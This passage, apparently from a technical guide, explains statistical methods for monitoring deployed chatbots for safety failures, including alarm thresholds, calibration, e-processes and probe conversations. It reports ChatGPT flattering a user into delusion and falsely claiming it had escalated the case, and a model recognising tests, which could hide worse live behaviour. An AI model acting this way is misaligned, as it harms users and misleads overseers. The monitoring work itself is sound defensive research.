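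*WATCH* reweights the earlier cases to match the current mix of inputs, so a mild change in that mix causes no alarm. A second test checks only the inputs. If the main test raises an alarm and the second detects no change, the likely cause is that the same inputs now lead to different outcomes. Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with a system that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The monitor should not raise an alarm for a shift towards younger patients, whose risk is low and easy to predict, but it should for a new microbe that is especially severe in children.

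A chatbot's failure rate can also rise either because users start asking about riskier subjects or because the model starts answering the same questions worse. Both should trigger a review if the rate crosses the limit, because users get harmful answers either way. A team should record the topic and length of every conversation it grades, to help reviewers determine which happened and decide whether to look first at the model or at how people are using it.

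## Alarms inside a single conversation

Developers need an alarm inside each conversation to help a person whose conversation is going wrong now, because a monitor that counts failures over thousands of conversations can't do that. After every turn, a classifier scores the conversation so far, and the software raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The software can then stop the conversation, pass it to a stronger classifier or call in a human reviewer. For example, *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025), a small feasibility study, had Claude Opus 4.1 judge each new user message and each answer for signs of an unhealthy attachment, given the full preceding dialogue.

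### One threshold for the whole conversation

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies the simplest alarm of this type. After each turn t, the monitor computes a score s(t), such as a classifier's estimated probability that the conversation is safe. It raises an alarm at the first turn where s(t) falls below a fixed threshold λ. If the scores are 0.97, 0.91, 0.62 and 0.88, a threshold of 0.7 causes an alarm at turn 3, and the higher score at turn 4 doesn't cancel it. A threshold of 0.5 causes no alarm.

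The false-alarm risk covers the whole conversation:

R(λ) = P(s(t) < λ at some turn t, given that the conversation is safe).

A conversation triggers an alarm exactly when its lowest score is below the threshold λ, so only that score matters for choosing λ. The developer collects human-labelled conversations, keeps the safe ones and records the lowest score in each. Raising λ catches more unsafe conversations but also flags more safe ones, so the developer wants the highest λ that keeps the false-alarm risk within a chosen limit ε.

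The obvious method is to pick the λ that flags a share ε of the labelled safe conversations, but this gives slightly too many false alarms on new ones. Conformal risk control corrects for this by counting one extra false alarm. With n safe conversations and an observed false-alarm rate R̂(λ), it takes the largest λ for which

n/(n + 1) × R̂(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

With 200 safe conversations and a limit of 5%, this allows nine false alarms, because (9 + 1)/201 is just under 5%. The threshold is therefore the tenth-lowest of the 200 conversations' lowest scores.

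This guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. The developer has just one set, and an unlucky draw can produce a threshold that causes too many false alarms. The stricter method calculates an upper confidence bound U(λ) on the false-alarm risk and takes the largest λ for which U(λ) ≤ ε. The risk is then at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for a δ the developer chooses.

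The table compares the three methods for 200 safe conversations, with ε = 5% and δ = 5%. The last row uses an exact binomial bound.

| Method | False alarms allowed among the 200 | Average false-alarm rate on new conversations | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate at most 5% | 10 | 5.5% | 58% |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 5.0% | 45% |
| Upper confidence bound | 4 | 2.5% | 3% |

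Schirmer and colleagues use a somewhat more cautious bound, which would allow only three false alarms here. This exact binomial bound also needs more data. At a 5% limit, conformal risk control needs at least 19 safe conversations, while the exact binomial bound needs 59. At a 1% limit, the minimums are 99 and 299.

A developer who cares more about missed failures can limit those instead by calibrating on the unsafe conversations and choosing the smallest λ that meets the limit. But labelled failures are scarce, and the resulting threshold may flag many safe conversations.

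All these guarantees depend on later conversations resembling the calibration data. A threshold calibrated on test conversations loses them in a product where users discuss other topics or have longer conversations.

### Results on attack conversations

Schirmer and colleagues applied both methods to conversations that Anthropic published in 2022, in which testers tried to get harmful answers from a model over several turns. Each conversation is rated for whether the attack succeeded. After every turn, the researchers ran Llama Guard, a general safety classifier from Meta, on the conversation so far and used its estimated probability of "safe" as the score.

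False alarms stayed within the chosen limits. Power, the share of unsafe conversations that got an alarm, remained below 0.8. With a poor classifier, the methods still limit false alarms but produce fewer correct ones. On a data set of single exchanges, power was close to 1 with a classifier that the data set's creators had trained to detect harmful text as the model produces it. Schirmer and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifier, which is plausible, but the task also changed.

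In a test on mathematical reasoning, the monitor performed much worse when it used the model's own confidence in the words it generated, which takes less compute than an external classifier. When the monitor was allowed to flag up to about 30% of correct solutions, it caught more than 90% of the wrong ones with the external classifier and about half with the model's own confidence.

The simple thresholds also raised alarms earlier than two more elaborate monitors based on sequential tests, but one of those monitors caught more failures on the attack conversations. This complicates the comparison, because each monitor's delay is averaged over only the failures it caught. A monitor that also catches difficult cases near the end of a conversation will look slower, even if it is just as fast on the easy ones. The delay is measured as a fraction of the conversation's length, not as the time since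 the harmful answer. Because the ratings cover whole conversations, an alarm halfway through may come before the harm or well after it.

### Using the whole history of scores

The more elaborate monitors come from Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*. They designed their method for AI agents, which complete a task in many steps, and it predicts whether the final result will be wrong. A plain threshold reacts to one low score. E-valuator asks how typical the whole sequence of scores is of failed runs compared with successful ones:

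M(t) = probability of the scores so far in a failed run ÷ probability of the same scores in a successful run.

Nobody knows these probabilities, so the method estimates the ratio. For each step t, it trains a simple classifier on labelled runs to predict success from the first t scores. By Bayes' rule, the ratio is the predicted odds of failure multiplied by the overall odds of success. If 80% of runs succeed and the classifier gives the current run a 40% chance of success, the ratio is (0.6/0.4) × (0.8/0.2) = 6.

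If the probabilities were the true ones, this ratio would be an e-process, and raising an alarm when it reached 1/α would keep the false-alarm rate at or below α for runs of any length. For a 5% limit, the threshold is 20, which the ratio reaches in this example when the predicted chance of success has fallen to about 17%.

Because the ratio is an estimate, the limit can fail. In the mathematics test by Schirmer and colleagues, this version exceeded its limits of 5% and 10% on solutions from a small Mistral model. E-valuator's second version takes the highest ratio from each run in a separate set of successful runs and uses these values to set a threshold that, with high probability, at most a share α of new successful runs will ever cross. This calibration is almost the same as that of the upper confidence bound above, but it uses a different running score.

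Sadhuka and colleagues report that E-valuator had more power and stopped failing runs earlier than plain thresholds on six data sets with three agents. Schirmer and colleagues found later alarms instead. The attack conversations in Schirmer's study are closer to a chat product than agent tasks are, but the two studies used different data and classifiers, so they don't settle which method is faster. A developer can calibrate both methods on the same labelled conversations and compare them. The plain threshold needs less labelled data, because E-valuator trains a classifier for every step and needs enough runs that reach each one.

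The two papers also differ on whether E-valuator can limit missed failures. Schirmer and colleagues write that it can't, while Sadhuka and colleagues note that one can swap the two hypotheses. The swapped test measures evidence that a run is succeeding and flags runs that never provide enough. It would therefore raise alarms only at the end of a run, too late to protect anyone in a conversation.

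### Longer conversations get more false alarms

If a developer picks a threshold that flags 1% of safe answers in a single-turn test, false alarms will add up over the turns of a conversation, as a grader's errors do. If the scores are independent, the threshold will flag 4.9% of safe five-turn conversations, 18% of those with 20 turns and 39% of those with 50. Correlation between the scores slows this increase, but extra turns can never raise a conversation's lowest score.

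Calibrating the threshold on whole conversations corrects the overall false-alarm rate, but long conversations still get more false alarms than short ones. Suppose 90% of safe conversations have five turns, 10% have 50, and the threshold gives 5% false alarms overall. If scores are independent across turns, the threshold flags about 3% of the short conversations and 25% of the long ones, so the long ones account for about half of all false alarms. If long conversations then grow from 10% to 30% of the total, the overall false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 9.4%, even though the model and classifier haven't changed.

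Scores may also drift with length, just as a grader's accuracy can. Schirmer and colleagues list this as a limitation of using a single threshold and suggest that future work set a separate threshold for each step.

A separate threshold for each turn would need far more data, because the developer has to divide the permitted false alarms among the turns. Dividing 5% equally over 50 turns leaves 0.1% for each, and conformal risk control then needs at least 999 safe conversations that reach turn 50. If one in ten gets that far, the developer has to label about 10,000 safe conversations. Grouping the turns is more practical. The developer could set one threshold each for turns 1 to 5, turns 6 to 20 and all later turns, and allow each group a third of the 5%. This needs at least 59 safe conversations that reach the last group, though a few hundred would give a more stable threshold.

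### From alarms to a failure rate

Alarms inside conversations also provide information about the model as a whole, but the alarm rate differs from the failure rate for the same reason that a grader's observed rate does. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 conversations contain a failure, and that the alarm catches 80% of failures (slightly better than Llama Guard did) and flags 5% of safe conversations. The alarm then goes off in 650 conversations, only 160 of which contain failures, and misses 40 failures. If the failure rate doubles to 4%, the alarm rate rises only from 6.5% to 8%.

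Reading only the flagged conversations would give a failure rate of 1.6%. Suppose the team also reads 500 random unflagged conversations and finds two failures. That rate implies about 37 failures across all 9,350 unflagged conversations, which brings the total to 197, or 2.0%. The 95% interval runs from 1.6% to 2.9%, and all of that uncertainty comes from the unflagged conversations.

The alarm rate is still useful as an early indication because it requires no extra work and covers every conversation. An e-process set to detect a rise in the alarm rate from 6.5% to 8% would need about 2,700 conversations, which a large product has within minutes. But the increase in long conversations described above would raise the alarm rate to 10.8% without any change in the model, a bigger jump than a doubled failure rate causes. A jump in alarms is therefore a good reason to grade more conversations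 immediately, but it isn't enough by itself to conclude that the model has become worse.

Once alarms start stopping conversations, the team no longer sees how those conversations would have ended. These censored conversations are the riskiest ones, so treating them as if the user had simply left makes the estimated failure rate too low. Alarms may also protect users better while the underlying model gets worse. A developer can reduce the problem by running the alarm silently for a while before letting it act, which also provides calibration data. A silent period is hard to justify for alarms about suicide, because someone should respond to every one from the start.

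### A classifier that warns the model

An alarm can also change what the model reads while letting the conversation continue. Sheoran and Hao tested this in their medical benchmark. A classifier based on GPT-4.1-mini used the earlier conversation as context to label each user message as "benign" or as one of five risk categories. If it chose a risk category, the software put a safety tag in front of the message that named the category and the behaviour expected of the model. The software did not check the model's answers.

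Under live attack, the tags reduced GPT-4.1-mini's unsafe answers at turn 4 from 78.8% to 26.6%. At turn 2, 46.1% of answers were still unsafe. The classifier's accuracy at naming the category fell from 95.5% at turn 1 to 48.5% at turn 4, but it rarely mistook an attack for a benign message (1.5% at turn 4). Sheoran and Hao conclude that even a tag with the wrong category offers some protection.

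Every conversation in the experiment was an attack, and the classifier tagged nearly every message, so a fixed warning in front of every message might have worked just as well. A test arm with that warning and no classifier would show how much the classifier contributes.

The classifier is worth having only if it leaves harmless messages alone. It flagged 45 of 100 harmless prompts, while a classifier based on Claude Sonnet flagged 16. Sheoran and Hao call false alarms the main obstacle to deployment, but they overstate the result when they write that nearly half of safe patient queries would be flagged. The prompts came from XSTest, whose safe questions deliberately resemble unsafe ones, so ordinary patients' questions would probably cause fewer false alarms per message. However, these were single prompts, and false alarms would add up over a conversation.

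Even the better classifier would produce mostly false alarms in ordinary use. If 1% of messages were harmful and error rates stayed the same, about 6% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 2% for the GPT classifier. A correct alarm means only that the user asked for something risky. The model may well have refused, so these alarms can't be counted as model failures. The harm from a false alarm depends on how the tag changes a harmless answer, which the experiment didn't measure. A false alarm would do little harm if it made the answer slightly more cautious, but more if it led the model to refuse to explain a prescription.

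### Signals without an action: the Brooks transcripts

In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner, that he had made a mathematical discovery and that the fate of the world depended on him. With Brooks's permission, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed more than a million words of the exchange, which lasted about 300 hours. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Adler writes that OpenAI's own safety tooling "repeatedly flags ChatGPT's messages to Allan".

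According to Futurism, Adler ran OpenAI's classifiers on Brooks's conversation himself, after it had ended. They flagged more than 85% of the ChatGPT messages he tested for "unwavering agreement" with the user and more than 90% for affirming the user's uniqueness. OpenAI had publicly released the classifiers from its research with the MIT Media Lab. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) described that research on 21 March, about two months before the conversation. It is unclear whether OpenAI was running the classifiers on live conversations at the time.

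Adler says that OpenAI had capable classifiers but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop" (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*). OpenAI replied that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the model responds to people in distress. The evidence supports the claim that OpenAI had a tool that could have detected the problem, but it doesn't show that OpenAI received a warning and ignored it.

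The percentages also aren't enough to set a threshold, because they come from one conversation that had already gone badly wrong, and there are no figures for ordinary conversations. Flags were so frequent that an alarm at the first one would have gone off almost immediately, but it might do the same in many harmless chats. For example, a chatbot that praises a user's wedding speech may also be affirming their uniqueness. A better rule for flattery would count how many of the last 50 messages the classifier flagged, because flattery does harm as it accumulates. The calibration methods above also work for this count, as long as the developer has labelled examples of long, harmless conversations.

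Even a well-calibrated alarm needs someone to receive it. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report what had happened, it told him it had marked the conversation for human review as a "high-severity incident". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT has no such ability. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological effects and offering the transcripts, but in its first personal reply the team explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him.

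## Why alarms misfire

People soon stop responding to an alarm that is usually wrong. Even a correctly designed test can raise many false alarms if a team runs it on many slices at once, if several failures share one cause, or if people start using the product differently.

### Twenty categories at once

Suppose a team tests 20 harm categories separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the categories are independent and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

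Testing only the overall rate avoids this problem but can miss a decline in a single category. Li simulated a mild drop in quality on one topic. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected the drop at any of three sampling rates, but one that tested each topic separately detected it.

The next example has 200 graded conversations in each of 20 categories. The baseline failure rate is 5%, so the team expects 10 failures per category. The table shows the five categories with the most failures, and the other 15 have at most 12 each. The p-value is the chance of seeing at least as many failures as the category had if the rate is still 5%. The e-value is the probability of the result at a 10% failure rate divided by its probability at 5%.

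| Category | Failures | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | e-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 24 | 0.00007 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 1,236 |
| Medical advice | 20 | 0.0027 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 | 62 |
| Hate speech | 19 | 0.0058 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 | 29 |
| Fraud | 18 | 0.0121 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 14 |
| Privacy | 16 | 0.0444 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 | 3 |

Without a correction, all five categories would raise an alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm by the 20 tests, which gives each test a p-value limit of 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, even if the categories are correlated. With the correction, only self-harm raises an alarm, and medical advice narrowly misses the limit.

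The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among all the alarms raised, counted as zero when no alarms are raised. To keep it at or below 5%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with i × 0.05/20. It finds the last p-value within its limit and flags the category it belongs to, along with all those before it. Here it flags self-harm, medical advice and hate speech. This guarantee is weaker, because the chance of at least one false alarm can exceed 5%. Whether that is acceptable again depends on the consequences of a false alarm. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) notes that the procedure also needs valid p-values and suitable dependence between the tests.

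The team can also average the e-values. If no category has got worse, each e-value has an expected value of at most 1, so their average does too, however the categories are correlated. The average here is 67, above the threshold of 20 for a 5% error rate, so the team can conclude that at least one category has got worse. To find out which, the team can use Hartog and Lei's rule, which flags a category only if the average is at least 20 in every group of categories that includes it. The rule flags self-harm, whose lowest group average is the 67 for all 20 categories, but not medical advice, whose average with the 15 quiet categories is only about 4.

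Averaging is most useful when several categories get moderately worse. Three e-values of 150 would bring the average to at least 22, although none reaches the 400 that a Bonferroni correction would require. But e-values can be much less powerful than p-values when the sample size is fixed, as Hartog and Lei acknowledge. The p-value methods are better for a monthly report, while e-values are better for a monitor that the team checks every day because they remain valid at every check.

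Splitting conversations into slices also slows detection. An e-process with an alarm threshold of 100 takes about 580 conversations to detect a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4%. If the conversations are split evenly into 20 slices, the Bonferroni threshold is 2,000, and detecting the same rise in one slice takes about 960 conversations from that slice, so the team has to grade about 19,000 in total. Most of the delay comes from dividing up the data, not from the higher threshold, so a team should choose a few important slices in advance.

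Reviewers who scan the logs for whatever looks worst are testing many slices without counting them. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this kind of search reports false patterns when a language model does it. The tasks were harmless, such as finding dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. Between 40% and 95% of the patterns reported without a statistical test were false, judging by attempts to reproduce them with new queries.

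Testing the proposed patterns on new queries, with a version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values, brought the false discovery rate down to around the 10% target. It also produced 36% fewer true discoveries on average for the same number of queries. Some of that loss occurred because half of the queries went to testing, which left fewer for the search. A safety team faces the same trade-off, because it can't confirm a pattern with the same conversations that suggested it.

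### Categories with five attacks

Cisco's multi-turn test used only five attacks for most combinations of model and category, so each successful attack adds 20 points to the success rate. GPT-5.4's overall rate was 24.68%. If its true rate were 24.68% in every category and the attacks were independent, about one in ten categories with five attacks would show a rate of 60% or more by chance.

With 20 such categories and a Bonferroni correction, only five successes out of five would count as evidence of a higher rate. A category with a true rate of 60% would produce that result only 8% of the time. When even a serious increase would rarely cross the corrected threshold, the category should only prompt more testing. Conley and Chang similarly call such categories a "hypothesis generator" and recommend more attacks before drawing conclusions.

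Suppose two of the 20 categories show success rates of 60% or more in their first five attacks. The tester runs 40 new attacks in each, all in separate conversations, and raises an alarm for any category with 16 or more successes. A category with a true rate of 24.68% triggers the alarm about 2.3% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% triggers it more than 99% of the time. The follow-up takes 80 attacks instead of the 800 needed to test every category this thoroughly. However, a category with a true rate of 60% has a 32% chance of showing fewer than three successes in its first five attacks and missing the follow-up.

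Conley and Chang also pool the attacks in each category across all 15 models, which gives 75 attacks for most categories. That is enough to identify topics that are difficult for models in general, but not to tell which model has the problem.

### Failures that arrive together

Failures can arrive in groups because one user starts ten similar conversations in an evening, thousands of people copy the same prompt from social media, or a server fault cuts off the system prompt for an hour. A test that treats these failures as independent overstates the evidence.

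Suppose a team grades 1,000 conversations a week, with a baseline failure rate of 2%, and raises an alarm at 28 or more failures. If failures are independent, about 5% of weeks will produce a false alarm. Now suppose failures come in groups of five, with an average of four groups a week. The average is still 20 failures a week, but about 21% of weeks will have six or more groups, which means at least 30 failures and a false alarm.

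The e-process has the same weakness. Once a harmful prompt starts to spread, the next conversation is more likely to contain it, so the chance of a failure rises above the baseline and the guarantee no longer holds.

Grading a small random sample mostly solves the problem for small groups. If the team grades one conversation in 20, it will rarely pick two from the same group of five, and the design effect falls from 5 to 1.2. But if 1,000 people use the same failing prompt, about 50 of those conversations will be in the sample. The team can limit the sample to one conversation per user and one per near-identical prompt each day. This limit gives too little weight to a failure that reached 1,000 people, so the team needs a separate count of how many people each failure affected.

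A reviewer can also treat each day or week as one observation and compare its failure rate with the normal variation between days or weeks. This allows for shared causes that nobody has identified, provided they don't last longer than the chosen period. However, measuring the normal variation takes months of records, and the alarm comes later.

### A monitor that never stopped firing

In August 2026, *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* reported how a monitor with a mathematical guarantee behaved on dependent data. The monitor tracked software that corrects forecasts as new measurements arrive. The study used three forecasting models and five data streams, none of them chatbot logs: two of readings from electrical transformers, and one each of weather, electricity use and traffic.

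The monitor was supposed to limit the chance of a false alarm to 5% per run. That limit assumes exchangeability, meaning that the scores would be just as likely in any other order. The forecast scores broke this assumption, partly because each one covered 96 time steps and shared 95 of them with the next. If the assumption had held, about 7 of the 135 runs would have raised an alarm, but all 135 did, some more than 1,000 times. The replacement detectors also raised alarms in all 135 runs.

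Some of the alarms on the real streams may have been correct, since the researchers do not claim that those streams were stable. Their control experiments give stronger evidence of false alarms. When they gave the monitor independent artificial scores, it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. When they ran the complete system on artificial data that contained no real change, it raised an alarm in all 60 runs. The monitor was working properly, but the system it monitored produced dependent scores even when the data were stable.

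The false alarms did harm because each one automatically made the software adapt faster and partly reset its estimate of its own uncertainty. During a period of large errors in the weather data, repeated alarms kept this response active. With one forecasting model, the error at the worst moment was 12 times that of the same software without the monitor. With the other two, the errors grew past the study's safety limit in all six runs. Further tests traced this breakdown to the reset, since faster adaptation alone did not cause it.

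Conversations with different users probably depend less on one another than successive weather readings do, so these alarm rates don't apply to chatbots, but the feedback problem could. If an alarm automatically switches a chatbot to a stricter system prompt, users may argue with the refusals, which makes their conversations longer and changes the monitor's data. An alarm should therefore trigger either a review by a person or an automatic response that does little harm if the alarm is false.

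A team can check its monitor by running it many times on a quiet month's conversations, each time in a new random order. Shuffling removes the dependence on order, so the false alarm rate should stay within the guaranteed limit. If alarms are rare in the shuffled data but frequent in the original order, either failures come in groups or the failure rate changed during the month. If alarms are frequent in the shuffled data too, the baseline or the software is probably wrong.

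### Longer conversations, same model

The overall failure rate can also rise because people have longer or riskier conversations with an unchanged model. The table starts with the mix of conversations and the failure rates from the earlier sampling example. The last column shows what the overall failure rate would be if the mix had stayed the same.

| Situation | Short: share and failure rate | Long: share and failure rate | Overall rate | Rate at the original mix |
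|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90%, 1% | 10%, 11% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| More long conversations, same model | 70%, 1% | 30%, 11% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| More long conversations, worse model | 70%, 1% | 30%, 14% | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| Fewer long conversations, worse model | 98%, 1.5% | 2%, 20% | 1.9% | 3.4% |

In the second row, the overall rate doubles although the model has not changed. A monitor with a 2% baseline would raise an alarm after about 600 graded conversations. In the last row, the model has become much worse, but the overall rate falls slightly because long conversations have become rare.

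To standardise the failure rate, the team calculates the rate in each group and averages the results using fixed shares, here 90% and 10%. The groups can combine length and topic, such as long conversations about health. A rise in the overall rate splits into two parts:

change in overall rate = sum of (new share − old share) × old rate + sum of new share × (new rate − old rate).

In the third row, the overall rate rises by 2.9 points, of which 2.0 come from the change in the mix and 0.9 from the model's worse performance. The standardised rate rises by only 0.3 points because it gives long conversations their old weight of 10%. A team that standardises to the same mix for years will therefore give too little weight to failures in kinds of conversation that have become common.

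Some new conversations may have no earlier counterpart, for instance after a product adds a language. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), which presents a method for checking credit-risk models, reports such new groups separately. Reporting them separately makes sense here too, because they have no baseline.

How well standardising works depends on the groups used. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) tested standardising on language-model tasks grouped by a property called depth, which is not conversation length. The test kept the model's behaviour fixed and changed only the mix of depths. Predictions based on separate rates for each depth had an average error of 3.8 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for a single pooled rate. Because some error remained even with the model's behaviour fixed, a small rise in a standardised rate is not proof that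 the model has changed.

Rare groups also make the standardised rate noisier. With 1,000 graded conversations and the original mix, the rate's 95% interval is about ±0.8 points. If only 2% of conversations are long, the sample contains about 20 of them, and the interval widens to about ±1.5 points. Three length bands and 20 topics would give 60 groups, many nearly empty, so the team would have to merge groups or grade extra conversations from the rare ones.

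Standardising can also hide an effect that the model caused. A model that flatters its users may keep them talking for longer, which leads to more failures. Using a fixed mix of conversation lengths removes that effect from the rate. The team should therefore use the overall rate to start a review and the standardised rate to help reviewers decide where to look first.

A change in the mix of conversations can be enough to double a model's failure rate. In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 wrote the next answer in real chats from its own period of use and from GPT-5.2's. Only the conversations differed, since the model and the test environment were the same. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the rates differed by a factor of at most about 2.5.

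They also found that, for the median category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models. They caution that system prompts also changed during those periods, so changes in how the models were used may not fully explain the variation.

### Silent changes

A company that builds a product on another company's model may not know when that model changes. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 model services for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to the possible first tokens of its answer and found 37 suspected changes that nobody had announced. At GPT-4.1's prices, tracking one service this way costs about 14 cents a year.

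This method can show that something changed, but not whether the change was in the model, its instructions or the hardware, or whether it affects safety. Only 23% of the services reachable through a large marketplace reveal the probabilities it requires. For the others, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes a method that needs only the model's answers.

System prompts can change without notice too. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 when Grok users on X got a version with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

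The grader may also change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared three graders with their newer versions on the same research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient, while the new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each proposal. If a safety grader similarly began passing nearly everything, the measured failure rate would fall and the alarm would stop going off.

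Zhang and Yang propose testing a new grader on about 200 reference examples before switching to it. The examples should come from the grader's actual task, because the new Mistral model could still tell good from bad in code reviews. If the new grader is only stricter or more lenient overall, the team can recalibrate its scores. If it ranks the examples differently, the team has to regrade the old conversations. If it gives nearly everything the same score, the team shouldn't use it.

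Faults in the records can look like a change in how people use the model. If the logging software starts splitting conversations after an hour, long conversations seem to disappear and their failures show up among the short ones. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied a similar problem in a system that predicts which customers will leave. Reweighting the data gave accurate estimates when customers had really become less active, but large errors when a fault had set their recorded activity to zero. A team should check the records before standardising them.

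### Fixed probe conversations

A set of probe conversations helps to tell these causes apart. Every day, the team sends the same user messages from, say, 200 conversations through the product. It also sends them to the model without the product's system prompt, and has the grader reassess 200 stored transcripts that people have already labelled. The table shows how each kind of change would usually affect the results.

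| Cause of a rise in the live failure rate | Probes through the product | Probes without the system prompt | Regraded transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer or riskier conversations | no change | no change | no change |
| New model version | more failures | more failures | no change |
| New system prompt | more failures | no change | no change |
| Stricter grader | more failures | more failures | more failures |

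The probes should include conversations in which the model sometimes fails, because those in which it always or never fails are unlikely to reveal a small change. If about 10% of the 200 probes fail, the 95% interval is at most ±4 points for the daily rate and at most ±1.6 points for a weekly average. Small changes therefore take a week or more to confirm.

The grader check has to be fast enough to keep up with the main monitor. Li's monitor rescored one of 200 labelled answers after every five new items, and waited up to 300 items after an alarm before attributing it to the product. When Li made the grader's instructions stricter, the monitor correctly attributed the alarm to the grader in 110 of 120 runs on one data set and in all 120 on the other. In a separate test with an artificial shift and a shorter wait, Li used only 50 labelled answers and rescored one after every 20 items. The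 monitor wrongly attributed the alarm to the product in 48 of 60 runs on one data set and 58 of 60 on the other. The whole monitor in the first setup cost about 64% as much as having the strong grader assess everything.

A fixed set of probes can't reveal failures on subjects it doesn't cover, and developers may gradually tune the model to pass it. The model may also recognise the probes as tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from a test or from real use. It identified at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, but classified only 5.38% of real conversations that way. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its probe results may stay the same while its live failure rate rises.

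Probes built from real conversations are harder for a model to recognise as tests. With users' permission and identifying details removed, the team can keep each conversation up to a certain message and have the current model write the next answer. But this tests only one new answer at a time, so it misses problems that build up over several of the model's own answers.

The probes also need to run on the same systems as the live product. Williams and colleagues predicted that in 1.7 of 100,000 cases, GPT-5.4 would misuse its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, and they attribute the error mainly to differences between the test environment and the live product.

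If the standardised rate rises while results on all the probes stay the same, the cause may be a subject that the probes don't cover or a change in use within the team's broad groups. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a method for finding such causes. The method first tests whether performance fell sharply in any sufficiently large subgroup, then keeps every explanation that the data don't rule out. With little data, nearly all of the explanations may remain, so reviewers will still have to read the failed conversations.

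## Choosing a threshold and defending it

A false alarm wastes reviewers' time, and a missed problem leaves users getting harmful answers for longer. To justify a threshold, a team has to say how bad each mistake is and how often it will happen.

### What each mistake costs

Let P be the probability, given the data, that the failure rate has really risen above the baseline by more than the margin. A review is worthwhile when

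P × cost of missing the rise > (1 − P) × cost of an unnecessary review.

If missing a rise is five times as bad as running an unnecessary review, the team should start a review once P, the probability of a rise, is above 1/6 (about 17%), even if the model is probably fine.

P depends on the data and on how common real rises are. If 2% of checks hide a real rise, the odds before seeing any data are 1 to 49. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio between a rise and no rise. The ratio that justifies a review is therefore

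49 × cost of an unnecessary review ÷ cost of missing the rise,

which is 9.8 in this example. An alarm at a ratio of 100 would make sense only if an unnecessary review cost about twice as much as a missed rise. These figures are for a single check. A team that monitors continuously can wait for more data before it decides, so it may reasonably set a higher threshold.

### How many alarms are real

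Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is only 5%. If the failure rate has really risen in 2% of checks, 1,000 checks include 20 real rises. A test with 80% power detects 16 of them and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other 980 checks, which is 49. Only 16 of the 65 alarms, about one in four, are real. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and the same power, about three in four are real.

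Keeping the power at 80% under the stricter limit takes about 1.9 times as many conversations. The table also shows what happens if the team tightens the limit without grading more conversations.

| Rule, over 1,000 checks | Real rises caught | Real rises missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false-alarm rate | 16 | 4 | 49 | 25% |
| 0.5%, same number of conversations | 9 | 11 | 5 | 65% |
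| 0.5%, 1.9 times as many conversations | 16 | 4 | 5 | 77% |

Tightening the limit without more data prevents 44 unnecessary reviews but misses about seven more real rises. This is worthwhile only if missing a real rise is less bad than conducting about 6.6 unnecessary reviews. For a serious harm, the rule with more false alarms is better.

The base rate also changes over time. Right after a major update, perhaps 10% of checks coincide with a real rise in the failure rate, and 64% of alarms from the first rule are then real. In a quiet period with a base rate of 0.5%, only 7% are real. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) describes a similar decline for drugs, where a smaller share of statistical warnings is real the longer a medicine has been on the market. It suggests that thresholds might vary with the product's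 age.

A team can't learn its base rate from alarms alone, because it never investigates the checks that didn't raise one. Reviewing a few of those checks at random each year would give a rough estimate.

### Margins for severe and mild harms

The same costs can be used to set the margin. A review pays for itself if it prevents enough failures before the next check, so the smallest rise worth reviewing is

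margin = cost of a review ÷ (conversations before the next check × share of extra failures the review prevents × cost of one failure).

Suppose a review takes 40 hours of staff time and prevents half of the extra failures over the next 100,000 conversations. If the team would spend two minutes to prevent one insulting answer and ten hours to prevent one answer that encourages self-harm, the margin is 2.4 percentage points for insults and 0.008 percentage points for self-harm. These values are invented, and many people would spend far more than ten hours to prevent an answer that encourages self-harm, which would make that margin even smaller.

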